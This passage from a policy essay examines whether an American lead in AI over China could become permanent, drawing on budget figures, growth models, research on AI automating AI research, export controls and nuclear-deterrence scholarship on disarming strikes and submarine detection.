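| Next-generation technology and autonomy | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |
| Drones and counter-drone technology | $75 billion | 5.2% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | 3.8% |
| AI supercomputing | $29.5 billion | 2.0% |

The supercomputing alone would be twice Scharre's share. The larger figures include a lot besides AI. Officials said $53.6 billion of the drone money was for autonomy, drone platforms and "contested logistics", meaning supply under enemy attack (DefenseScoop, 2026). Much of that would pay for airframes, motors and transport.

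Congress may not provide the money in this form. Only $1 billion of the new office's $54.6 billion is in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The rest is in a $350 billion package that would need a separate law. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called such a law "not an option" in June, according to Smith's *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (2026). Michael said that without the package the Pentagon would buy less and move more slowly, and might give up some conventional weapons to protect funding for the cheap autonomous ones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests, for drones and much else, into regular funding. The committee argues in its explanatory statement that one-time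 payments alone will not bring progress, as was also the case with Replicator.

China does not publish how much it spends on military AI. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from public contracts that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. That estimate leaves out secret contracts and is too old to compare with an American request for 2027. Dollar figures also understate what China can buy, because its engineers and factories cost less.

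## Whether a lead in AI could become permanent

In 2026, Chinese AI developers are roughly five to eight months behind American ones. A lead of a few months matters little to an army that takes years to put new software into service. It would matter far more if the leader could use those months to pull further ahead, as some researchers expect once AI does most of the work of improving AI. AI now speeds up that work at the companies that build it, though probably not yet enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

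### Why a few months might be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for "complete world domination", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument depends on how long the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence takes. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts it, even if the first project's lead is small. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none will get far ahead.

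In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considers an AI lead between the United States and China. He expects the leader to run billions of automated scientists, each smarter than any human, and to make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that speed, a lead of one to three years would equal ten to thirty years of ordinary progress. The American-led coalition had a lead of about that size over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

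Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough if progress is faster still, because the leader would have superhuman systems while its rival had only human-level ones. The leader might then shut down the rival's forces by hacking, without first building any new weapons.

The Gulf War is an imperfect comparison because the coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the technology did so much damage partly because Iraqi units had dug in badly and posted too few lookouts. A country that led only in AI would have designs for better weapons but would still need to make them. Hacking needs no factory, so the argument that a lead of only months could become permanent depends heavily on hacking, and on whether it could reach a rival's nuclear forces.

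### When a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

Whether a lead widens depends on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries follow the same path, with one always four months behind, and that AI capability doubles every four months. The leader is then always twice as capable as the follower, so its relative lead neither grows nor shrinks.

Now suppose growth is hyperbolic, which means that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The simplest formula for the leader's capability is 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. A follower with a lag of L months has the capability the leader had L months ago, or 1/(T − t + L). Dividing the first by the second gives the leader's advantage:

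ratio = (T − t + L) / (T − t)

| Months left before T | Leader's capability | Follower's capability, four months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.22 | 9 |

The follower in this example makes no mistakes and doesn't slow down. To keep the ratio at 1.33 with one month left, it would have to cut its lag from four months to ten days.

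Arbel and Tokson write that self-improving AI gives a durable lead only if growth is exponential, which they doubt it will be. But exponential growth would keep the lead constant, and only faster growth would widen it. Their better argument is that growth has limits. No real quantity reaches infinity, so a shortage of chips, electricity or ideas must eventually make growth level off. A follower that kept going would then reach the same level four months after the leader. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those months to stop the follower, by force or by cutting off something it needs.

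### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed account from inside a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain, because it counts lines and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

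Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on getting a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

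The evidence is weakest on judgment, meaning the choice of what to try next. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

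The parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up also limit how much faster the whole job can go, a rule engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would go only five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

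Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong the effect would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips. The obstacle is that each improvement is harder to find than the last. From data up to about 2025, they assume that developers must double their research effort every time they double the efficiency of their methods, just to keep up the same pace. Better AI can supply some of that extra effort. Acceleration sustains itself if:

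return to research × extra research effort per point of AI capability × points gained from greater efficiency > 1

The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at 1 and the third at 6.5, so each point must add at least 15% to research effort. With these values, doubling the efficiency of the methods raises the score by about 4.5 points. At 15% a point, that roughly doubles research effort, which is what the next doubling of efficiency requires.

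They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. If researchers' output rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff believed, each point raised output by about 9%. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, and progress would slow unless the company hired more people or bought more chips.

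This result is fragile, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that methods become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold. With that figure alone changed, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. Correcting other figures would have the opposite effect, because the fourfold gain is probably too high and research effort has recently grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point.

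Self-sustaining acceleration could also stay limited to a few kinds of work or soon run out. AI is best at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and some of this work has limited room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth, and they think AI could improve quickly in programming and mathematics but slowly at messier work. This would change little for armies or factories at first.

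Forecasters disagree widely. In a study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power (chips and better methods combined) would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with strong prediction records, was 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These are different events, and if chips remained scarce, AI could reach that ability without the growth of computing power tripling.

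The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. The doubling time may keep shrinking, or it may have dropped just once, and the data so far would look the same in either case.

Even real acceleration might not favour the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements that organisations share can make the whole field accelerate, even when no organisation could accelerate alone. Rivals would then speed up together, and a developer that stopped sharing to protect its lead might lose the acceleration too.

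### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant by growing faster, without attacking anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that once machines can do all physical and mental work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, so a bigger country would pull away from a smaller one.

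Suppose one economy is twice the size of another and each grows at a rate proportional to its size, starting at 6% and 3% a year. The larger would be three times the size of the smaller after about eight years and six times its size after about thirteen. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger would stay twice as big. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

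He then raises objections to his own argument. A group of trading partners can grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other three-quarters could outgrow it by trading with each other. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks America could get there through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take America to about 70%. America's share can't rise eightfold from a quarter, so the 70% figure is right only if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's. That would be an enormous change, and Britain's took many decades.

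Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries can copy the leader's technology. American AI would be worth most when combined with the factories, workers and raw materials of other countries, so American companies would compete to sell it abroad. If a German firm used an American system to learn how to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely involve a group of American allies extending today's controls on chip exports.

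The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest. The gap lasted for well over a century, but Britain lost its lead to the United States, which had industrialised later. This precedent gives a country good reason to fear missing the technology altogether, but much less reason to fear coming second.

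A lead could reinforce itself even if AI never automates research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models gaps between two rivals in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces data that improve the AI, and the profits pay for more chips, but imitation counteracts all of these effects.

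In a much simplified version, suppose the gaps in quality and use start out equal and imitation shrinks each by 20% a year. If each gap also adds 10% of its size to the other every year, both shrink by 10% a year, and about a third of each is left after ten years. If each adds 30%, both grow by 10% a year and are more than two and a half times as large after ten years. A modest change in how strongly quality and use reinforce each other can determine whether a lead fades or lasts.

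Sytsma ran thousands of simulations and got both results. He drew many of the numbers from wide ranges because nobody has measured them, so the simulations cannot show which result is more likely. To set the upper limit for self-improving AI, he assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive imitation, but how much would survive is the point in dispute. The model still offers one useful finding, that a follower gains much more by responding while the gap is small than by waiting until it is obvious.

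### How leads leak

AI developers have lost leads in many ways. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

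Sometimes a rival needs only to learn that something works in order to copy it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, but kept its methods secret. According to Arbel and Tokson, researchers had long suspected that this approach would help, and o1 confirmed it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in a similar way. The use of the atomic bomb in 1945 also revealed the main secret, that such a weapon could work, but the Soviet Union still needed four years, the help of spies and a huge industrial effort to make one.

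A developer can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A company can limit distillation by selling to fewer customers, but then it earns less. Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

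People take knowledge with them when they change employers, and this no longer helps only the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones.

Theft could erase a lead at once. Aschenbrenner warned in *Situational Awareness* that China could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. If the stolen model could do AI research, China could use it to begin its own rapid improvement, perhaps with less caution. He believed that speed alone was not enough, because American companies guarded their secrets so badly that their lead would not last.

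Leaks might become rarer if AI did the research. One reader of Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued on the forum LessWrong that a company staffed by AI systems would have no employees for a rival to hire or recruit as spies, and that its defences against hacking would improve along with its models. Some routes would remain open, because the company would still sell access to its models and its whole lead would be stored in a few files that could be stolen.

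### The gap between American and Chinese models

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI had earlier measured a lag of three months and 7 points. The gap between open and closed models is not quite the same as the gap between China and the United States, though people often treat it that way because many of the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

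On the measure behind the finding, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score in November 2025, five months before Kimi came out. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.1, matched GPT-5 eight months after GPT-5's release. The margins of error are wide, and those for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

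Public tests may also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, based on private tests that developers cannot prepare for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Some American companies also use new models internally before releasing them, which hides part of their lead. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

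The gap in points is a better sign of a runaway lead than the gap in months, because if growth were hyperbolic, a follower could stay four months behind while the difference in scores kept growing. The increase from 7 points to 8 fits that pattern but is far too small to distinguish from noise.

### Chips and export controls

Knowledge spreads much less easily when using it takes expensive machines and years of practice. The best example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship any to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. Even here, hiring helped a rival, though the effort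 has taken many years.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules several times, but in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not Nvidia's best. The controls have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on chips was. The United States also has roughly five times as much computing power as China, which is consistent with the controls having an effect, although it would have had a lead without them because its companies spend more.

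Based on these figures from Epoch AI, the controls appear to have held back Chinese computing power more than Chinese models. The computing estimates for the two American models are speculative.

| Model | Country | Released | Calculations used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 500 trillion trillion | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 trillion trillion | 150.0 |
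| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 trillion trillion | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 trillion trillion | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the computing. If methods become three times as efficient each year, half a year's progress would cut the computing needed by less than half. Distillation, clever engineering forced by the chip shortage, and training aimed at the tests could explain the rest. These figures show that a country can stay close behind with far fewer chips. They do not show that the export controls failed, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them.

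Developers also use only a small part of their chips' computing power to train finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI systems did the research, they would need chips both to run and to test ideas. With five times as much computing power, the United States could run about five times as many automated researchers of the same quality, and China could not close that gap by reading papers or copying models' answers.

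China might still close the gap by building more chips and power plants. Aschenbrenner argued that the older chips China can already make are good enough if it produces them in quantity, and that electricity will be the tighter limit on the largest data centres. In ten years, China has added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Arbel and Tokson say it added that much in 2024 alone, but it actually added about a third of the American total that year. That is still far more than the United States added, and a country that gets its chips late could use them sooner if it already has the power to run them.

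## What nuclear leadership gave, and whether AI could undo it

To make a lead in AI permanent, a country would have to stop its rival from catching up, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons they could use to resist. Nuclear weapons have made their owners very hard to invade, but having more of them than a rival has brought much less advantage, and researchers still dispute whether it has brought any. AI could therefore settle a contest between great powers only if it took away a country's ability to retaliate. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, gives good reasons to doubt that it could in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His argument is less secure for submarines, which have to stay hidden for decades after they are designed.

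### The American monopoly

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender compared with the Soviet Union's entry into the war. After the war, the American nuclear monopoly brought the United States few identifiable gains. The Soviet Union still installed communist governments across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. It also rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international body. Hatz cites a study that attributes the rejection to Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance.

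The monopoly may have kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have invaded without it. The monopoly did make sending American soldiers home less risky. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

The arsenal was also small. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% without forcing a surrender. These years therefore give little idea of what a country could have demanded with thousands of bombs and no nuclear rival.

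### Whether superiority wins crises

*Standoffs*, a chapter of Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's 2017 book on nuclear threats, tests whether nuclear weapons help a country get its way. It uses 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more countries demanded a change and threatened force. A threat counts as successful if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Countries with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, and countries without them 32%. Challengers succeeded 16% of the time when only they had nuclear weapons, and 33% of the time in all other cases.

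Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for conventional strength, the stakes and earlier conflicts, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they do not conclude that the bomb makes threats weaker. Their explanation is that most threats aim to take or recover something, such as an island or a captured crew. A nuclear attack might destroy it, and would hurt the attacker far more than getting it would help. Argentina refused to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, although Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina had none. However, their list of failures includes no American threat from 1945 to 1949, so the 16% figure is a poor guide to the American monopoly.

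Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, asked a narrower question and got a different answer. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he studied crises between nuclear-armed countries and found that the side with more nuclear weapons won more often. He assumes that each side raises the risk of nuclear war until one gives way. A country that would suffer less in such a war can accept more risk, so its opponent gives way first.

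Nuclear superiority seems to have helped the United States in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It had more than seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which took its missiles out of Cuba. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, object that such accounts leave out what the stronger side conceded. President John F. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

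Kroenig's statistics are also fragile. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reran his analysis of 26 pairs of opponents in a draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority* (2013). In his original analysis, a link as strong as the one he found had about a 0.3% chance of appearing if superiority made no difference. That chance rose to 4% when they corrected an error in how the data grouped the two sides of each crisis, and to 7% when they also corrected for the small sample. Researchers usually accept no more than 5%. This does not prove that superiority is useless, but several of the cases are also doubtful. The data include France in 1961, when it had no usable nuclear weapons, and a Belgian hostage rescue in the Congo, flown in American aircraft, which is counted as an American victory over the Soviet Union.

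Higgins and colleagues found a steadier link between having second-strike capability and winning crises, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. Kroenig defended his finding on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, saying that it had survived many checks and that other scholars had long accepted his data source.

Counting cases may not show whether nuclear superiority matters, because countries choose which crises to enter. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that a country facing a stronger and more determined rival usually backs off before a crisis starts. The countries that go ahead are well matched, so superiority will seem not to matter even if it has kept weaker countries out. Downes and Glaser expect nuclear strength to affect the result when a surprise threat gives the target no chance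 to stay out.

One of Sechser and Fuhrmann's case studies is the Soviet–Chinese border crisis of 1969. They list the Soviet demand for talks as a failure because some fighting came before China agreed, but they count it as a success under a looser definition. Using the looser definition did not change their overall result, but the data include only ten nuclear successes, so a few such decisions can shift the percentages noticeably.

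Others think superiority helps only in some crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that findings conflict because studies include different kinds of crisis. *Threading the Needle* (2025) limits the advantage to countries that are resisting a demand, have weak conventional forces and have far more nuclear weapons than the challenger. This is much narrower than a general power to make rivals obey, and a country in that position often threatens to escalate only as a last resort.

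### Why more weapons stop helping

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) that superiority is worth very little once both sides have second-strike capability. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker can destroy 90% of them. The remaining 30 could destroy 30 of the attacker's cities. If the attacker spends heavily to raise that 90% to 95%, 15 warheads survive. Almost nothing it could win is worth losing 15 cities, so an attack makes no more sense than before.

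Scholars call this change the nuclear revolution. In earlier wars a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a strong army protected the population. Nuclear weapons removed that protection. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive, but with nuclear weapons it can deter an invasion on its own. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its own.

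Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

Kroenig replies to Jervis that losing 15 cities is still better than losing 30, so a leader who expects to lose fewer will hold out longer. In a roundtable on Kroenig's 2018 book at H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, Charles Glaser thought this failed to overturn the older argument. They disagree about how leaders think when any outcome of a war would be a catastrophe, and nobody has fought a nuclear war that could settle the question.

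Governments have acted as if nuclear superiority were worth something. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* describes research showing that they have kept trying to make their rivals' nuclear forces easier to destroy. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States had, or would soon have, a force able to disarm its rivals. Preble and Ruiz think that pursuing such a force wastes money and provokes arms races. Both views could be right if governments must keep working to protect their weapons in order to retain a second-strike capability. AI could make that work harder.

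### AI and nuclear weapons compared

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | The ability to destroy cities without defeating an army | Better, faster or cheaper work in many fields, including weapons research |
| Breadth of use | Mainly deterrence | Most industries and military branches |
| Counting strength | Warheads, missiles and submarines, roughly | Chips, roughly; the quality and use of models with difficulty |
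| Whether more stops helping | Largely, after secure second-strike capability | No known point, though each improvement may cost more |
| Speed of catching up | Four years to the first Soviet bomb | About five to eight months for Chinese models |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies |

Nuclear weapons are easier to count than AI is to measure, but estimates still vary widely. Higgins and colleagues report estimates of effectively zero to 90 warheads for India and 70 to 400 for Israel. A government can tolerate such errors because it mainly needs to know whether enough of its own weapons would survive an attack. It has no similar test for AI. A general can't judge how well a rival's army would fight from a score on a programming test.

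Private ownership makes a lead in AI harder to keep, because AI companies want to sell abroad, whereas no company sells warheads on the open market. It also makes the lead easier to use, since sales at home spread AI through the economy.

### Whether a gap can close

Brose argues that a country could always close a gap in missiles but might never close one in AI. He has a point about missiles, since a government knows what to build and can judge when it has enough, but "always" is too strong. The Soviet Union took about 25 years from the first American bomb to match the American number of long-range missiles, at great expense. Britain and France never came close to matching either superpower, and they didn't need to, because a much smaller force that could survive an attack was enough to deter one.

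Gaps in AI have so far closed faster. In Situational Awareness, even Aschenbrenner compares dismissing China with dismissing Google when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI looked far ahead, but Google was a serious competitor within a year and a half. Hatz also describes the philosopher Toby Ord's study of spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even with security as tight as that at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, the main ideas behind advanced AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

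Brose could still be right about the future if AI research starts to speed itself up. Even then, a permanent gap is less dangerous to a country that can still retaliate. It might become poorer than its rival and lose influence abroad, but the rival could not safely invade it. Brose would have to show that AI can defeat the nuclear deterrent to establish that falling behind in AI is more dangerous than falling behind in missiles was.

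### Why a disarming strike would be hard

AI could cancel a rival's deterrent by enabling a disarming first strike, which destroys all of the rival's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. Fearon considers this unlikely even with superintelligence. The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, missile trucks, bombers in the air and weapons in deep bunkers at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned.

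Small chances of failure add up quickly. Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 targets and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% each, that rises to 82%, which still leaves almost a one-in-five chance that at least one target survives. If the chances are linked, a single mistake could spare dozens of weapons. For example, software that misreads one kind of camouflage could miss every launcher that uses it.

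Nobody could test the plan realistically either. Engineers can improve an air traffic control system because it runs every day and they can see what goes wrong, but an attack on every Chinese or Russian nuclear weapon would happen only once. Simulations would depend on guesses about the things the enemy hides. If an AI system put the chance of success at 99.9%, a president would have no good way to check the figure.

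A defender can also make the attack harder without having advanced AI of its own. Fearon's main examples are randomisation, decoys and air gaps.

Randomising a launcher's movements removes patterns that AI could learn. If a commander chooses its next position by tossing a coin in private, an adversary can't predict the choice from past movements. Randomisation doesn't protect the launcher from a sensor that can see where it is now.

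**Decoys** give the attacker more targets. If a country has 100 missile trucks and 900 convincing copies, the attacker must tell them apart or hit all 1,000. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that combining data from many sensors well enough to tell real trucks from decoys may be beyond any computer. Approximate solutions are good enough for many hard problems, such as playing chess, but not for this one, because a few missed launchers could destroy several cities.

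**Air gaps** keep weapons and their controls off outside networks, so a hacker cannot reach them from a distance. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, still got into a plant with no internet connection. Submarines and mobile launchers also have to receive orders by radio. Fearon suggests strong encryption and random codes on paper. He adds that cutting communications would disarm a country only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

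Fearon accepts that an AI system able to brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons would defeat all these measures. He doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the victim's top five problems. This is a fair reply, but his argument shows only that a disarming strike is extremely hard by any known method. It cannot rule out a method that nobody has thought of.

### Why a perfect defence would be hard

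AI could also neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by helping a country stop every weapon fired at it. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its partners reported stopping 99% of some 300 weapons. Many of those weapons were slow drones, and all carried conventional explosives. A defence that stopped 99% of 300 nuclear warheads would still let about three through.

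An attacker could also get around such a defence. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, and large numbers of cheap decoys. A defender might try to break into a missile's communications, but the attacker could program the missile before launch and send it no further instructions. A bomb also doesn't have to arrive by missile. An undersea drone could carry one into a harbour, and smugglers who can bring in tonnes of drugs might bring one in by land. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

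These methods would preserve the deterrent but make the world more dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city would be hard to guard and could fall into the wrong hands. A missile that accepts no instructions after launch cannot be called back. Fearon acknowledges that restoring a threatened deterrent could be costly and dangerous. A government that feared losing its deterrent might also see a reason to attack first.

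### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Other writers think AI will expose the weapons that are hardest to find. Situational Awareness predicts that better sensors will locate even the quietest submarines, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also list a "transparent ocean", the tracking of mobile launchers and a missile shield among the ways AI might undo deterrence. They present these as possibilities and do not estimate their likelihood.

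An attacker who finds a mobile launcher still has to hit it before it moves away. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and by then a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker would have to track every truck until the warhead landed and steer the warhead on the way, or fire from much closer. The small drones Aschenbrenner describes would avoid the delay by waiting beside the launchers, but they would have to cross long distances, keep their batteries charged and report back without being detected.

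AI would also help countries hide their nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "fog of war machine" that produces elaborate deceptions, and treat it as a danger to stability. A country could use the same tool to protect its deterrent by faking radio traffic and launcher movements.

Submarines are the harder case for Fearon. Pruet and colleagues imagine a tenfold speed-up in detection research, which would upset long-term naval plans. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its missiles into the 2080s. In that scenario, by the time the twelfth left for its first patrol, the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners now expect when the submarines retire.

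One way to detect a submarine is to measure how its steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Detectors made from superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, can pick up very faint disturbances but need extreme cooling. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make the detectors easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues say nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. AI could also help separate a submarine's signal from background noise, or combine magnetic readings with other kinds of readings.

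Physics limits how much a better magnetic detector would help. The magnetic disturbance from a submarine weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive has only ten times the range. Even if that raised the range from 500 metres to 5 kilometres, watching ten million square kilometres of ocean, about a tenth of the Atlantic, would take more than 120,000 detectors. A country with Aschenbrenner's robot factories could perhaps build them, but its rivals would probably notice and could destroy some or confuse them with magnetic decoys. Other detection methods might have longer ranges.

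Time could matter more than range. Fearon is probably right that a rival could counter each new sensor, but a navy cannot replace its submarines in two or three years. Some countermeasures would be quicker. Andrew Lim, who has written with Fearon on deterrence, suggests that missile submarines could hide in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't follow. Moving submarines there would still take planning, and some countries have no suitable lake.

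The country that made such a breakthrough might not benefit for long. The United States keeps most of its deployed long-range warheads on submarines, and Britain relies on submarines alone. If the method spread, these two countries could lose more than Russia or China, which keep a larger share of their warheads on land.

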